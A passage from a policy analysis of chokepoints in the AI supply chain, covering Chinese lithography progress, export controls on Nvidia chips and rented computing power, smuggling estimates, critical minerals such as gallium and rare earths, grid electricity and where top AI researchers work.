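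ASML's presence may also help governments enforce controls, because its engineers visit the plants and may notice when a company moves a machine it bought for ordinary chips to an advanced production line. This is a version of Farrell and Newman's panopticon effect, and governments would lose it if ASML left. For these reasons it is probably better to license repairs, keep refusing upgrades and hold full withdrawal in reserve. The case for withdrawal would be stronger if governments expected AI to become decisive within two or three years, since Chinese toolmakers would need longer than that to use what they learned.

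### China's own lithography machines

China has begun to build immersion machines in very small numbers. TrendForce (2026) cites a report of about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, for SMIC, CXMT and Hua Hong. Even 20 would be less than a quarter of the number China imported in 2025. Tom's Hardware reports that the first machines are for testing on production lines, and that nobody has published their speed or alignment. They reportedly print 28-nanometre-class features in one exposure and could reach 7 nanometres with several exposures.

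AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* uses ASML's history to estimate when Chinese machines could support large-scale commercial production. One method adds the time the world industry took to the date when China started. The industry took 30 years to get from its first DUV research machine in 1988 to TSMC's 7-nanometre production in 2018. Adding 30 years to 2002, when China's oldest lithography company, SMEE, was founded, gives 2032. The other method matches China's latest prototype to an old ASML machine and counts the years ASML took to get from that machine to large-scale commercial production.

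| Method | Immersion DUV for 7 nm chips | EUV for 5 nm chips |
|---|---|---|
| History of the industry | 2032–2038 | 2038–2044 |
| Match with an ASML prototype | 2033–2036 | 2037–2039 |

These dates are based on a single company's experience, and China could be faster. It knows which approaches worked, and it has state money, stolen designs and former ASML staff. The global industry also had to earn money from each generation of machines before it could build the next, so solving technical problems took only part of those 30 years. But China's parts suppliers are weaker than ASML's were, and its factories have been reluctant to use inferior machines.

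Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis predicted in March 2026 that China would have fully domestic DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV machines by 2030. His EUV forecast conflicts with the table less than it seems to, because ASML's EUV machines were arguably pre-commercial from 2006 to 2019.

A Chinese laboratory has an EUV prototype, which reportedly includes parts from older ASML machines. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told ASML that it suspected a complete EUV machine had reached China. ASML denied this, and nobody has published evidence for the claim. A single machine would be valuable for study but could not supply a chip industry.

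### Other machines and their parts

China has made more progress with other equipment. The brokerage Bernstein estimates that local suppliers' share of chipmaking-tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. CSET found that between 2019 and 2024 Chinese companies gained world market share in six categories, including etching and cleaning, deposition, testing and advanced packaging, but not in lithography or process control.

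Deposition and etching therefore look weaker as chokepoints than they did in 2019, but American equipment still matters. Although China recorded only $2 billion of direct equipment imports from the United States in 2025, Nikkei Asia's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia* found record shipments to China from Singapore and Malaysia and concluded that American firms remain a vital source of advanced tools.

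Restricting parts and materials may be more effective than restricting complete machines. TrendForce reports that some critical components of the new Chinese immersion machines still come from Japan, and that delays at local suppliers have slowed production. By withholding these components, Japan could slow China's effort to build its own machines, the one development that would make controls on complete machines obsolete. China also relies on imported photoresists. According to AI Futures Project, Chinese firms make less than 1% of those the country uses for its main kinds of DUV lithography.

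Parts are smaller than complete machines and easier to resell. Chinese researchers have reportedly bought second-hand parts for their EUV prototype through intermediaries that hide the buyer. Fedasiuk and Torres would control complete machines first and parts later, because assembling a machine from parts is slow. That order made sense before China started building its own immersion machines, but now democracies should control both at the same time.

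### Verdict by machine type

| Type | Can democracies hold it? | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| EUV | Yes, probably into the late 2030s | A Chinese factory runs ordinary production on a domestic machine for months |
| Immersion DUV, new sales | Yes, until about 2033–2035 | Chinese output passes 50 machines a year and customers reorder |
| Immersion DUV, machines already in China | Only in part, through servicing and spare parts | Yields hold up at a plant that ASML no longer services |
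| Process control | Probably, but the evidence is thin | Chinese suppliers win advanced production lines |
| Deposition and etching | Not as whole categories | A narrow type turns out to have no Chinese maker |

EUV machines are the easiest to control. Only ASML makes them, China is far from having a substitute, and ASML loses no existing sales by continuing to refuse to sell them to China.

Whether to stop sales of new immersion machines to China depends on the aim. A government that wants to limit Chinese AI in the 2030s has good reason to stop sales of the NXT:1980i and better models soon, because every machine sold will work for many years. A government that cares only about the next two years would gain very little from a ban, while losing revenue and risking Chinese retaliation. Any ban would need the Netherlands and Japan to agree or at least comply, because ASML and Nikon make the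 machines.

Democracies shouldn't try to withhold all deposition and etching equipment. Chinese companies already make much of it, and a broad ban would shift customers to them from their foreign rivals. Narrower controls could still work for machines that only one or two companies make, such as the Japanese coating tracks that every advanced lithography line needs.

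## AI chips and rented computing power

Controls on chipmaking machines will mostly affect how many accelerators China can make in the 2030s. Today Chinese companies get most of their computing power from chips that American firms designed and TSMC made in Taiwan. They bought some of these chips legally, smuggled others into China and rent the rest abroad. A government could limit this access by acting on the chip designs, the factories or the data centres, with different results.

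### Design, fabrication and packaging

Chip designs are easier to replace than chip factories, so design is a weaker chokepoint than Nvidia's 86% share of the accelerator market would imply. AMD's MI325X scores 20,919 on the performance scale in American export rules, compared with 15,832 for Nvidia's H100 and H200, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Google and Amazon design accelerators for their own data centres. A company starting from nothing typically needs two or three years to bring a design into production, and longer to persuade programmers to rewrite their software for it.

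Chinese companies can design accelerators too, but they struggle to get them made. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said in the 2025 ChinaTalk interview *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that TSMC makes most American designs, while factories in China make the Chinese ones. He thought Huawei was probably stuck at the 7-nanometre generation. On paper, its Ascend 910C is slightly slower than Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022.

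Taiwan's 92% share of leading-edge fabrication is much harder to replace. Samsung and Intel also make advanced chips, but a designer that moves to another manufacturer has to redo much of its work. TSMC already knew the process when it built its first advanced plant in Arizona, but it still took more than four years to get from the announcement in May 2020 to volume production in late 2024. The plant can make only a small part of what American designers need. City Journal's *Trump's Misguided Chips Deal With China*, a 2025 opinion piece, reported that TSMC planned to make more than 10 million Nvidia chips in 2026. Replacing most of Taiwan's output would probably take until well into the 2030s.

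TSMC also does about 90% of advanced packaging. Packaging plants are quicker to build than chip factories, and Intel has its own packaging methods. The American company Amkor started building a plant in Arizona in 2025 and expected to begin production in early 2028. Without enough local packaging, chips from TSMC's Arizona factory have to go to Taiwan to be finished, so a new chip factory alone doesn't end the dependence on Taiwan. Packaging gives democracies less power over China, because Chinese companies can already do some of it. Huawei's 910C, for example, is two processors in one package.

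### The risk of losing Taiwan

Having so much production in Taiwan makes it easier to keep advanced chips from China, but a Chinese blockade or invasion could stop most of the world's supply. American designers would get almost no new accelerators, while SMIC could go on making chips for Huawei. Chinese companies would suffer too, since TSMC makes the chips they smuggle and rent.

The United States would still have the accelerators it already owned. ChinaTalk's October 2026 interview about lithography put the American stock at more than 30 million H100-equivalents, a unit that compares a chip's peak speed with an H100's. Suppose that after losing Taiwan the United States got no new chips, while China made 600,000 accelerators in the first year, each as good as an H100, and doubled its output every year. China's total would pass 30 million in the sixth year. Many of the American chips would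 be worn out or obsolete by then, but the United States wouldn't lose its lead at once.

Factories and packaging plants in other countries would reduce this risk, and they need not give China more access if the same export rules apply to them. According to a January 2026 presidential proclamation, American chip production was too small to meet domestic demand (Federal Register, 2026).

### Licensed sales

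The first American controls on AI chips, in October 2022, limited both a chip's arithmetic speed and the speed of its connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower connections but were otherwise about as fast as the chips they replaced. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in April 2026, estimates that Chinese customers bought nearly 240,000 of them before BIS restricted these models too in October 2023.

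Nvidia then designed the H20 for China. It has about 15% of the H200's arithmetic speed but very fast memory, so it is poor at training models and good at running them. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million before the Trump administration paused sales in April 2025. The administration allowed sales again that August, but Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying the chip.

In December 2025 Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy the much faster H200, and BIS eased its licensing policy the next month. Under the conditions in the Federal Register (2026), Nvidia can ship at most half as many H200s to China and Macau as it ships to American customers. An independent laboratory must test every shipment, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) also reports a 25%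 tariff on chips that enter the United States on their way to China.

Beijing was a bigger obstacle to Nvidia's H200 sales in China than US licensing. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reports that deliveries were negligible in July even though more buyers had licences. China admitted the first H200s in August, for ByteDance and Tencent. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), each company had American permission for up to about 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland.

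By November several large Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 H200s each. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* reports that another 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission. On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips, which include the H20 and H200, to China. It did not explain why. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that the United States never approved sales of the newer Blackwell chips.

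The figure of 600,000 is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. If that had paid for all 600,000 chips, each would have cost $4,000, a small fraction of the normal price. Nvidia may have sold many of them earlier or not yet recorded the sales, or the figure may be too high. The number matters because American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so the chips have already passed the main American control and Beijing could let them into the mainland whenever it chose.

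### Smuggling

ChinaTalk reports that CNAS estimated smugglers brought 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a 90% range of 17,500 to 780,000. ChinaTalk ran a similar simulation for 2025, combining many random guesses about the uncertain quantities, and got a median of 312,000 H100-equivalents. Part of the increase comes from better chips, since a Blackwell B200 has about two and a half times the performance of an H100.

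It can be hard to tell chip smuggling from renting out computing power. The Singapore firm Megaspeed has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips and is under criminal investigation. According to Rhodium Group, it is suspected of supplying American computing power to Chinese customers, which it could have done without shipping any chips to China. BIS put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities on the Entity List in late November.

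### Renting abroad

Renting lets Chinese companies use newer chips than they can buy. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, published in November 2026, estimates that they rent the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s abroad. That is a fifth of all the computing power available to them, but a third of what they can use to train the most advanced models, because rented chips come in larger clusters than domestic ones. Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, found signs of Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese laboratories. The laboratories must have rented or smuggled the chips.

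Epoch AI, a research organisation, tracks overseas sites with links to Chinese tenants. Three sites in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, hold 94% of the capacity it has found. To monitor this rented computing power, officials would have to inspect far fewer places than they would to find smuggled chips inside China.

ByteDance and Alibaba also asked to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, which would have roughly doubled the rented total. BIS returned the applications without acting on them, which kept the chips out of those data centres. Beijing, meanwhile, was keeping most H200s out of mainland China.

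### Chips made in China

The Commerce Department estimated in 2025 that SMIC could make only 200,000 of Huawei's 910C accelerators, City Journal reports. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* put production in 2026 at 300,000 to 600,000, many of them built with stockpiled processors that TSMC made before controls tightened. Huawei's target for logic dies implies production of about 800,000. ChinaTalk's range is probably the better guide because it allows for some production problems, but output would be lower without the stockpile.

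Sources also disagree about how good the chips are. McGuire rated the 910C close to an H100 on paper, while ChinaTalk's later article describes it as slightly worse than the H20 for training. Half a million 910Cs could therefore be equivalent to almost half a million H100s, or to far fewer. Heffernan (2026), in *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*, an investor's blog post, cites CNAS estimates that Huawei's newer Ascend 950 is about half as powerful as an H100 and that only 26% of SMIC's 7-nanometre chips work. Industry insiders had put that share at 40%.

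Jensen Huang argues that China can make up for weaker chips by linking four or ten times as many. McGuire agrees that this works up to a point, so total computing power matters more than the speed of any one chip. But China would need far more AI accelerators than it makes, and the ordinary chips it produces in large numbers can't train a frontier model.

### How much computing power China has

| Source | Estimate in H100-equivalents | Date of estimate |
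|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | April 2026 |
| Smuggled chips | about 450,000 | 2024 and 2025 combined |
| Chips rented abroad | 1–1.2 million | October and November 2026 |
| Chips made in China | about 1 million | October 2026 |

These add up to about 3 million, a tenth of the American stock. The total leaves out smuggling in 2026 and the H200s in Hong Kong. It also combines figures with different dates and methods, though most come from ChinaTalk.

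Other estimates of China's total supply are higher. In ChinaTalk's November model, rented chips make up a fifth of that supply. If so, the 1.2 million rented H100-equivalents imply a total of about 6 million. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates 4.6 million, rising to 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. The American lead is therefore between fivefold and tenfold when all chips on both sides are included. For training alone, the Institute for Progress estimates a lead of about sixteenfold.

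ChinaTalk tried to check its April estimate of 2.8 million with a second method. A companion article, also called *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, starts from the work that Chinese AI systems do. Running the models would keep 237,000 H100s busy all the time. Since chips doing this work are active only about 55% of the time, China would need 431,000 of them, plus 128,000 for training. The article then assumes that only 20% of China's AI chips are in use at any given moment, which again gives 2.8 million.

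The match is weak evidence because the share in use is so uncertain. The article's plausible range is 10% to 30%, which gives a total of about 5.6 million at the low end and 1.9 million at the high end. Almost any of the other estimates would have passed the same test.

An industry projection has similar problems. The research company IDC and the Chinese server maker Inspur expect China to have 2,576.5 exaflops (billion billion calculations a second) of AI computing power in 2026, according to Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026*. That equals about 2.6 million H100s if these are 16-bit calculations, or half as many if they are 8-bit, which an H100 does twice as fast.

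This uncertainty affects policy. John Moolenaar of the House committee on China has proposed limiting China's computing power to 10% of America's. With an American stock of 30 million, the limit would be 3 million, and officials couldn't say with confidence whether China was above or below it.

### The November 2026 rule

The interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is the first American control aimed directly at rented computing power. Suppliers need a licence to supply advanced AI chips to a foreign data centre if they know that it gives companies from China, or from other countries under a US arms embargo, access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". A company counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, wherever the company itself is based.

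To calculate a chip's total processing performance, multiply its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives 15,832. The threshold in H100s is then:

12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758

A data centre can therefore rent out at most 757 H100s, or 333 of the faster B200s, to these companies without a licence. This threshold is low, because large training runs use thousands of chips. Chinese companies would also struggle to avoid it by dividing their rentals, because data centres that share work over a network count as one. Renting 1.2 million H100s in separate groups of 757 would take almost 1,600 unconnected data centres.

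Suppliers have to ask data centres who their customers are and who owns those customers. If a data centre won't answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knows about the restricted use unless the supplier can resolve the doubt. The control also applies when a data centre changes customers after receiving the chips (National Law Review, 2026). Some indirect uses also need a licence, such as using the rented chips to train models for a restricted company (Jones Day, *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power*, 2026).

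Data centres that already served these customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one risk losing access to more chips. BIS will decide licence applications case by case, and ChinaTalk points out that BIS hasn't said what it will consider.

Suppliers need a licence for the five added countries (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil) even if no Chinese customer is involved. The exception for American-owned buyers requires the exporter to send BIS a monthly report with the number of chips, their destination and the companies in the sale. If BIS checks these reports against the chips in the data centres, it could produce much better figures than the ones above.

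The rule also makes it harder for Chinese designers to use foreign factories. Since January 2025 manufacturers have had to presume that certain advanced chips are restricted data-centre chips unless they can show otherwise. The new rule removes two ways of showing that a chip is not restricted when its designer is from China, the five added countries or certain other places. The designer will generally need approval or authorisation from BIS instead. In April BIS (2026) extended the deadline for designers' approval applications to 31 December 2026. The Financial Times reported that TSMC and Samsung had begun pausing shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and phone makers such as Xiaomi, so the rule is already affecting products other than AI accelerators.

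### Gaps in the rule

Chips in American data centres aren't exports, so the rule doesn't stop a Chinese company from renting them in Virginia. ChinaTalk expects the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to address this gap. It is less serious than smuggling because American companies can see these customers and cut them off.

The exemption for commercial recommender systems, which choose what a user sees next, could be more damaging. DayOne, which operates the two largest Johor sites, gets 69% of its revenue from a company that ChinaTalk thinks is probably ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Chips used to recommend videos can also train a language model, so BIS would need to check what the chips are doing as well as who the customer is.

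The legal basis is uncertain too. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was a service outside its export rules, and it supported a bill that would give it authority over such rentals. It now claims that its 2023 rules already prohibited some of them, a position Morrison Foerster calls contestable. A data-centre operator that followed the earlier advice would have a reasonable argument against a penalty, but that might not stop BIS from applying the new rule in future.

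### What stricter controls could achieve

ChinaTalk measures the rule's effect as a delay in the computing power that Chinese companies have for frontier training. In its model, each additional 10% of rented computing power that the rule removes adds a little over a month to the delay by the end of 2028, so the headline estimate of six months corresponds to removing roughly half. Chinese models would probably be delayed by less, because their developers can copy methods and train on American models' outputs.

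Rhodium Group compares two broader policies. In its transactional scenario, Trump lets Chinese companies rent American chips, but only through large American cloud companies. In the strict scenario, the US government enforces its controls on renting and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. Rhodium models each scenario with both slow and fast growth in China's chip production. For each version, it estimates how many times more computing power is installed in the United States than is available to Chinese firms.

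| Policy | 2027 | 2030, slow Chinese growth | 2030, fast Chinese growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7× | 5× | 3× |
| Strict enforcement | 12× | 17× | 5× |

Without strict enforcement, the comparable gap in 2027 would be 6×. By 2030, strict enforcement would more than triple the gap if Chinese production grows slowly, but increase it by only about two-thirds if production grows quickly. Controls on chips are therefore much more effective if controls on chipmaking machines also succeed in slowing Chinese production.

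Both scenarios depend on the government closing the smuggling and unregulated renting routes, which it hasn't yet managed. Rhodium Group thinks the most likely result is an inconsistent policy somewhere between the two.

The same ratio can also describe different situations. In the transactional scenario, a 5× gap includes chips that American companies rent to Chinese customers and could switch off. In the strict scenario, it would mean China had built a large chip industry of its own, over which the United States would have little control.

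Stricter controls also give Chinese companies a reason to switch to domestic chips. In The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, the investor Bob Chen calls the combined restrictions a "total lockdown" in the short term, but also a "huge boost" to domestic replacement. Alibaba says it is training its next Qwen models on its own chips. That doesn't show it has enough of them, and Alibaba has a reason to sound confident to investors.

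### The chip, the factory or the data centre

Chip manufacturing is the strongest chokepoint for a government that wants to slow China's AI. Chinese companies can design accelerators and package some of them, but they can't yet make enough good ones without TSMC or Samsung. This will probably remain true into the early 2030s, as long as China lacks the machines and memory to expand production. The judgement would be wrong if Huawei used up its stock of TSMC-made processors and still shipped well over a million accelerators a year.

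Finished chips are a poor point of control because the seller can't take them back. Access to rented chips is easier to withdraw, but controlling it works only if someone checks who is using them. The first real evidence will come after 17 February 2027, when it should become clear how many licences BIS has granted and whether the sites in Johor still serve Chinese customers without a licence.

For a government more worried about its own supply, the most dangerous dependence in this part of the chain is on Taiwan's factories, and stricter rules on Chinese buyers would not reduce it.

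## Minerals and electricity

Democracies control most of the chokepoints in chips and chipmaking machines, but China dominates the refining of several minerals that the chip industry needs. Democratic governments want to end that dominance, so they need to know how soon buyers could replace China as a supplier and how much that would cost. Electricity could also limit AI in democracies, though no foreign state controls it.

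### Gallium

The processors in AI accelerators are made of silicon, and gallium is used mainly in the parts around them. Gallium nitride makes compact server power supplies that waste less electricity as heat, according to *Tri sirovine iza AI booma*, an article in the Croatian business magazine *Lider*. Gallium arsenide is used in lasers, light detectors and radar. A gallium cut-off would therefore stop the makers of these components first, but a data centre needs power supplies as much as it needs accelerators.

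Gallium is produced only as a by-product of processing other ores. *Gallium* (Schnebele, 2026), a summary from the US Geological Survey (USGS), puts the average gallium content of bauxite, the main ore of aluminium, at 50 grams a tonne. When refineries dissolve bauxite to make alumina, the raw material for aluminium, some of the gallium dissolves too, and a plant with the right equipment can recover it. The world's bauxite contains more than a million tonnes of gallium, over a thousand years' supply at the current rate of production. Output depends on how many plants install the equipment, and few outside China have. In 2025 China made about 900 tonnes of primary gallium, while Russia and Japan together made about 9.

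The United States spent only about $15 million on imported gallium metal that year, so a higher price would matter little to the electronics industry. Running out of gallium would be much worse, because many military chips have no effective substitute for gallium compounds. Some lasers can use indium phosphide instead, but Tom's Hardware's *Inside the indium phosphide squeeze and the optical boom* reports that China refines about 70% of the world's indium and requires export licences for indium phosphide. Demand from AI data centres has already made indium phosphide scarce. Lumentum, which makes optical components, said in July 2026 that its indium phosphide plants were shipping over 30% less than customers wanted.

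### From the ground to the refinery

Other minerals affect AI less directly. Rare earths go into the magnets in hard drives and some data-centre motors. Graphite and cobalt go into batteries, including some that store power for the grid. Akimitsu compares who has the ore with who mines and refines it. The reserve and mining figures below are for 2025, and the refining figures are for 2024.

| Mineral | China's share of reserves | China's share of mining | China's share of refining |
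|---|---|---|---|
| Rare earths | 52% | 69% | 90% |
| Graphite | 32% | 78% | 93% |
| Cobalt | 1.3% | under 3% | 79% |

The International Energy Agency (IEA) has similar figures for the rare earths used in magnets. The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026) cites the IEA's estimate that China mined 60% of them in 2024 and refined 91%. China's share of finished permanent magnets was 94%, so a new mine elsewhere may have to send its ore to China unless someone also builds refineries and magnet factories outside China.

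Akimitsu concludes that the concentration was "built, not found". Gallium is the clearest case. USGS's *Gallium* (2021) records that China's production capacity grew from 140 tonnes a year in 2010 to about 600 in 2016. A large surplus began in 2012, and Kazakhstan, Hungary and Germany stopped production between 2013 and 2016. They still had access to the raw material but couldn't compete with cheaper Chinese metal.

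This means governments can break the gallium monopoly by paying for equipment, without finding new ore. Some monopolies that were built are still hard to break, such as ASML's in EUV. Geology matters more for cobalt, because the Democratic Republic of the Congo has half the world's reserves, and new refineries in Europe would still need Congolese ore. But cobalt is also the easiest of these minerals to do without. Cobalt-free batteries had more than 55% of the electric-vehicle market in 2025, up from about 10% in 2020.

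Graphite and rare earths are harder to replace. Manufacturers can make synthetic graphite from petroleum coke, but China produces 91–94% of the battery-grade supply. Magnets without rare earths are only about a tenth as strong as the best rare-earth magnets.

### How China has used its position

In August 2023 China began requiring export licences for gallium and for germanium, a metal used in optical fibre and infrared lenses. Each export had to have a committed end user, which made it hard for foreign buyers to rebuild their stocks, according to USGS's *Gallium* (2025). Even within China, the price of gallium rose from $240 a kilogram in June 2023 to $380 in June 2024. China exported 18.8 tonnes of germanium metal in the first nine months of 2024, down from 36.7 tonnes in the same period of 2023. But the licences didn't deter the United States from adding high-bandwidth memory to its export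 controls in December 2024.

China retaliated that month by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The ban did not stop American imports of gallium, which rose from 11 tonnes in 2024 to 25 in 2025, at an average price about 30% higher. Reported consumption stayed at about 19 tonnes. Since so little primary gallium came from outside China, most of these imports were probably Chinese metal resold by other countries, recycled scrap or old stock.

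The ban on germanium worked better. *Germanium* (Tolcin, 2026), another USGS summary, reports that American imports of the metal fell by two-thirds in 2025. But imports of germanium dioxide, much of which comes from Belgium and Canada, rose by more than half. Combined imports of the two, measured by germanium content, fell by a quarter.

The rare-earth controls of April 2025 did more damage. China required licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them, and Khaleej Times' *Investment in critical minerals falls in 2025* quotes the IEA's finding that some carmakers had to cut or suspend production. In October China announced much wider controls. A foreign company would need Chinese permission to export a product from a third country if Chinese rare-earth materials made up at least 0.1% of the product's value. The US has a similar rule for foreign goods with American parts, but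 its usual threshold is 25%. The IEA estimated that the October controls could put $6.5 trillion of annual production outside China at risk.

Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025) reports that Trump threatened a 100% tariff and a ban on exports of critical software. He and Xi Jinping then agreed a truce in Busan, South Korea, in which China suspended its October controls and the United States suspended its rule on companies owned by blacklisted firms. The US suspension was the clearest concession China had won with its mineral controls. China also suspended its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony, but kept its ordinary licensing. Antena 3's *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare* (2025) reported that the April licensing requirements for rare earths also stayed in force.

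The truce was still temporary in early December 2026. On 9 November China extended the suspension of the October controls to 10 January 2027. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen ten days later without announcing a breakthrough. On 24 November China extended the suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony to 27 January. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) notes that China still prohibits sales to American military users. American officials complain that China hasn't delivered all the minerals it promised.

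China's leverage hasn't stopped the United States from adding new controls, such as the remote-access rule, which took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China had threatened countermeasures that week, but that reimposing the rare-earth controls would wreck the truce. The threat of another cut-off may therefore make Washington more cautious without allowing Beijing to block new controls.

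### What it would take to replace China

China's controls have also made it more profitable to compete with China. Gallium and germanium cost 9 to 10 times as much in September 2026 as in 2023, according to *Niche metals test West's resilience to Chinese export curbs* (2026), a Reuters report published by Kitco. It cites an S&P Global forecast that plants outside China will be able to make 20 tonnes of gallium a year by the end of 2026, about 3% of what users outside China need. Eight announced projects could raise this to 386 tonnes a year by 2030, or 35% of what those users will need by then.

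China would still be the largest supplier, but it would have much less power. With an elasticity of substitution of 2, the cut-off formula gives a 35-fold increase in buyers' costs if China stops selling in 2026, and a little under threefold if it stops in 2030. In practice, other suppliers couldn't expand fast enough to meet demand, so governments would have to ration what was available. American manufacturers used 19 tonnes of gallium in 2025, not counting what was in imported wafers and components, so 386 tonnes could cover many essential uses if democracies agreed to share it.

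These plants are quick to build compared with a chip factory or a mine. The Greek company Metlen, which already refines alumina, plans to start making gallium in 2027 and reach 50 tonnes a year by 2028, as part of a €295.5 million investment that also covers bauxite and alumina. Metlen has had more trouble finding European customers. Move the Needle's *Europe can produce gallium. Who will buy it?* (2026) reports that European buyers have been reluctant to sign long contracts, while an American technology company has bought a quarter of the planned output.

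A long contract is risky for a buyer because Chinese gallium could become cheap again. China can make 1,600 tonnes a year but produced only 900 in 2025, so it could flood the market. Akimitsu therefore recommends guaranteed purchases or a price floor. If governments guaranteed producers $580 a kilogram, the average price of American imports in 2025, and the market price fell back to $240, paying the difference on 386 tonnes would cost about $131 million a year. That is roughly a third of the price of one EUV machine. New plants may need a higher guarantee, but even several times this amount would be small for a group of rich countries.

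Stockpiles could cover the years before the plants open. American manufacturers had 3.4 tonnes of gallium at the end of 2025, enough for about two months. A full year's supply would have cost $11 million at that year's import price, though it would cost much more now. China's end-user rule makes it hard to build such a reserve from Chinese metal, so governments may have to buy from recyclers and the new plants.

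Recycling helps more with germanium than with gallium. American companies recover gallium from factory scrap but not from discarded electronics. They can recover germanium from both factory waste and old military lenses. One optics company told Reuters that it had halved its germanium use in 18 months, partly by switching to other materials. S&P Global expects refineries outside China to meet about 48% of demand outside China by 2030.

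Rare earths and graphite will take longer. A new mine typically takes a decade or more to go from discovery to first production, including four to five years of construction. Refineries are also slow and expensive to build outside China, partly because few companies make the equipment. The IEA finds that only a handful of companies supply key machines for processing graphite. It also finds that collectors recover less than 5% of the rare-earth magnets in discarded products.

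Refining became more concentrated in 2025 for most minerals, but the IEA identifies rare earths as the notable exception, and the United States and Malaysia are already reducing China's share. *China retains dominance of critical raw material production* (2026), a review by BOFIT, a Bank of Finland institute, reports that the new capacity is still small and that global investment in critical minerals fell by 9% in 2025.

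Gallium is therefore the best place to start. Democracies could probably secure enough for essential uses by about 2030, while their dependence on Chinese rare earths and graphite will probably last well into the 2030s. The gallium forecast would look too optimistic if Metlen and the other new producers still lacked long-term buyers at the end of 2027, or if falling Chinese prices led them to cancel their plants.

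### Electricity

A shortage of electricity can delay a data centre as effectively as a shortage of chips. Data centres used 4.4% of American electricity in 2023, and Akimitsu cites projections of 6.7–12% by 2028. New power plants can't connect to the grid quickly enough to keep up. Their developers must first apply to a grid operator, which studies whether its lines can carry the extra power and what upgrades they need. The typical wait is now about five years, up from less than two in 2008. Projects with a combined capacity of about 2,600 gigawatts are waiting, though developers may abandon many of them. New transmission lines can take another four to eight years.

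*Chokepoints and the New Geography of Power* (Wood, 2026) warns against calling every constraint a chokepoint but lists electricity grids as an example of one. That is reasonable for a single substation that serves a whole region, but it doesn't fit AI's electricity supply. Utilities, grid operators, regulators and landowners can each hold up a project in one place, but none of them can cut off every data centre. A foreign government can't use the queue for grid connections to demand concessions either.

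Democracies can therefore do more about electricity by speeding up permits, grid studies and transmission-line construction than by controlling exports. If they don't, developers may build more data centres in countries with spare electricity, including autocracies such as the United Arab Emirates. The American government could still control chip exports to those sites, but the local government would control their electricity.

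## Skilled people

Talent is harder to use as a chokepoint than chips, machines or minerals, whose owners can refuse to sell them. Skilled people can leave their employers, move abroad and take much of what they know with them. There are also many of them, and no dominant supplier.

A democratic government can refuse someone a visa or forbid certain work, but it generally can't stop its own researchers from leaving. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights gives everyone the right to leave any country, with limited exceptions such as national security. China signed the covenant in 1998 but hasn't ratified it.

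The answer also depends on which skilled people a government has in mind. Leading AI researchers find better ways to train models and publish many of their methods. Process and lithography engineers get new chip factories and machines to work, and their employers keep most of what they learn secret. Technicians install the machines and keep them running.

### Where top AI researchers work

The best-known data come from *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) by MacroPolo, the Paulson Institute's research arm. It counts people as top researchers if they wrote a paper accepted by NeurIPS, an AI conference that takes at most about a quarter of submissions. It treats the country of a person's first degree as their country of origin. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), a follow-up for the Carnegie Endowment, adds figures on where these people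 worked.

| Share of top researchers | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| First degree from China | 29% | 47% |
| At US institutions | 59% | 42% |
| At Chinese institutions | 11% | 28% |
| Working outside their home country | 55% | 42% |

The figures come from random samples of 675 authors in 2019 and 867 in 2022. MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* gives a margin of error of 7 percentage points, so chance probably doesn't explain the changes.

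The United States didn't lose its Chinese researchers in those years. People with a first degree from China made up 27% of top researchers at American institutions in 2019 and 38% in 2022, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. Multiplying each figure by the American share in the table gives about 16% of the world's top researchers in both years. But China was producing many more top researchers. In 2019, 56% of those with Chinese first degrees were at American institutions, and the same arithmetic gives about 34% for 2022. Most of the additional researchers presumably stayed in China.

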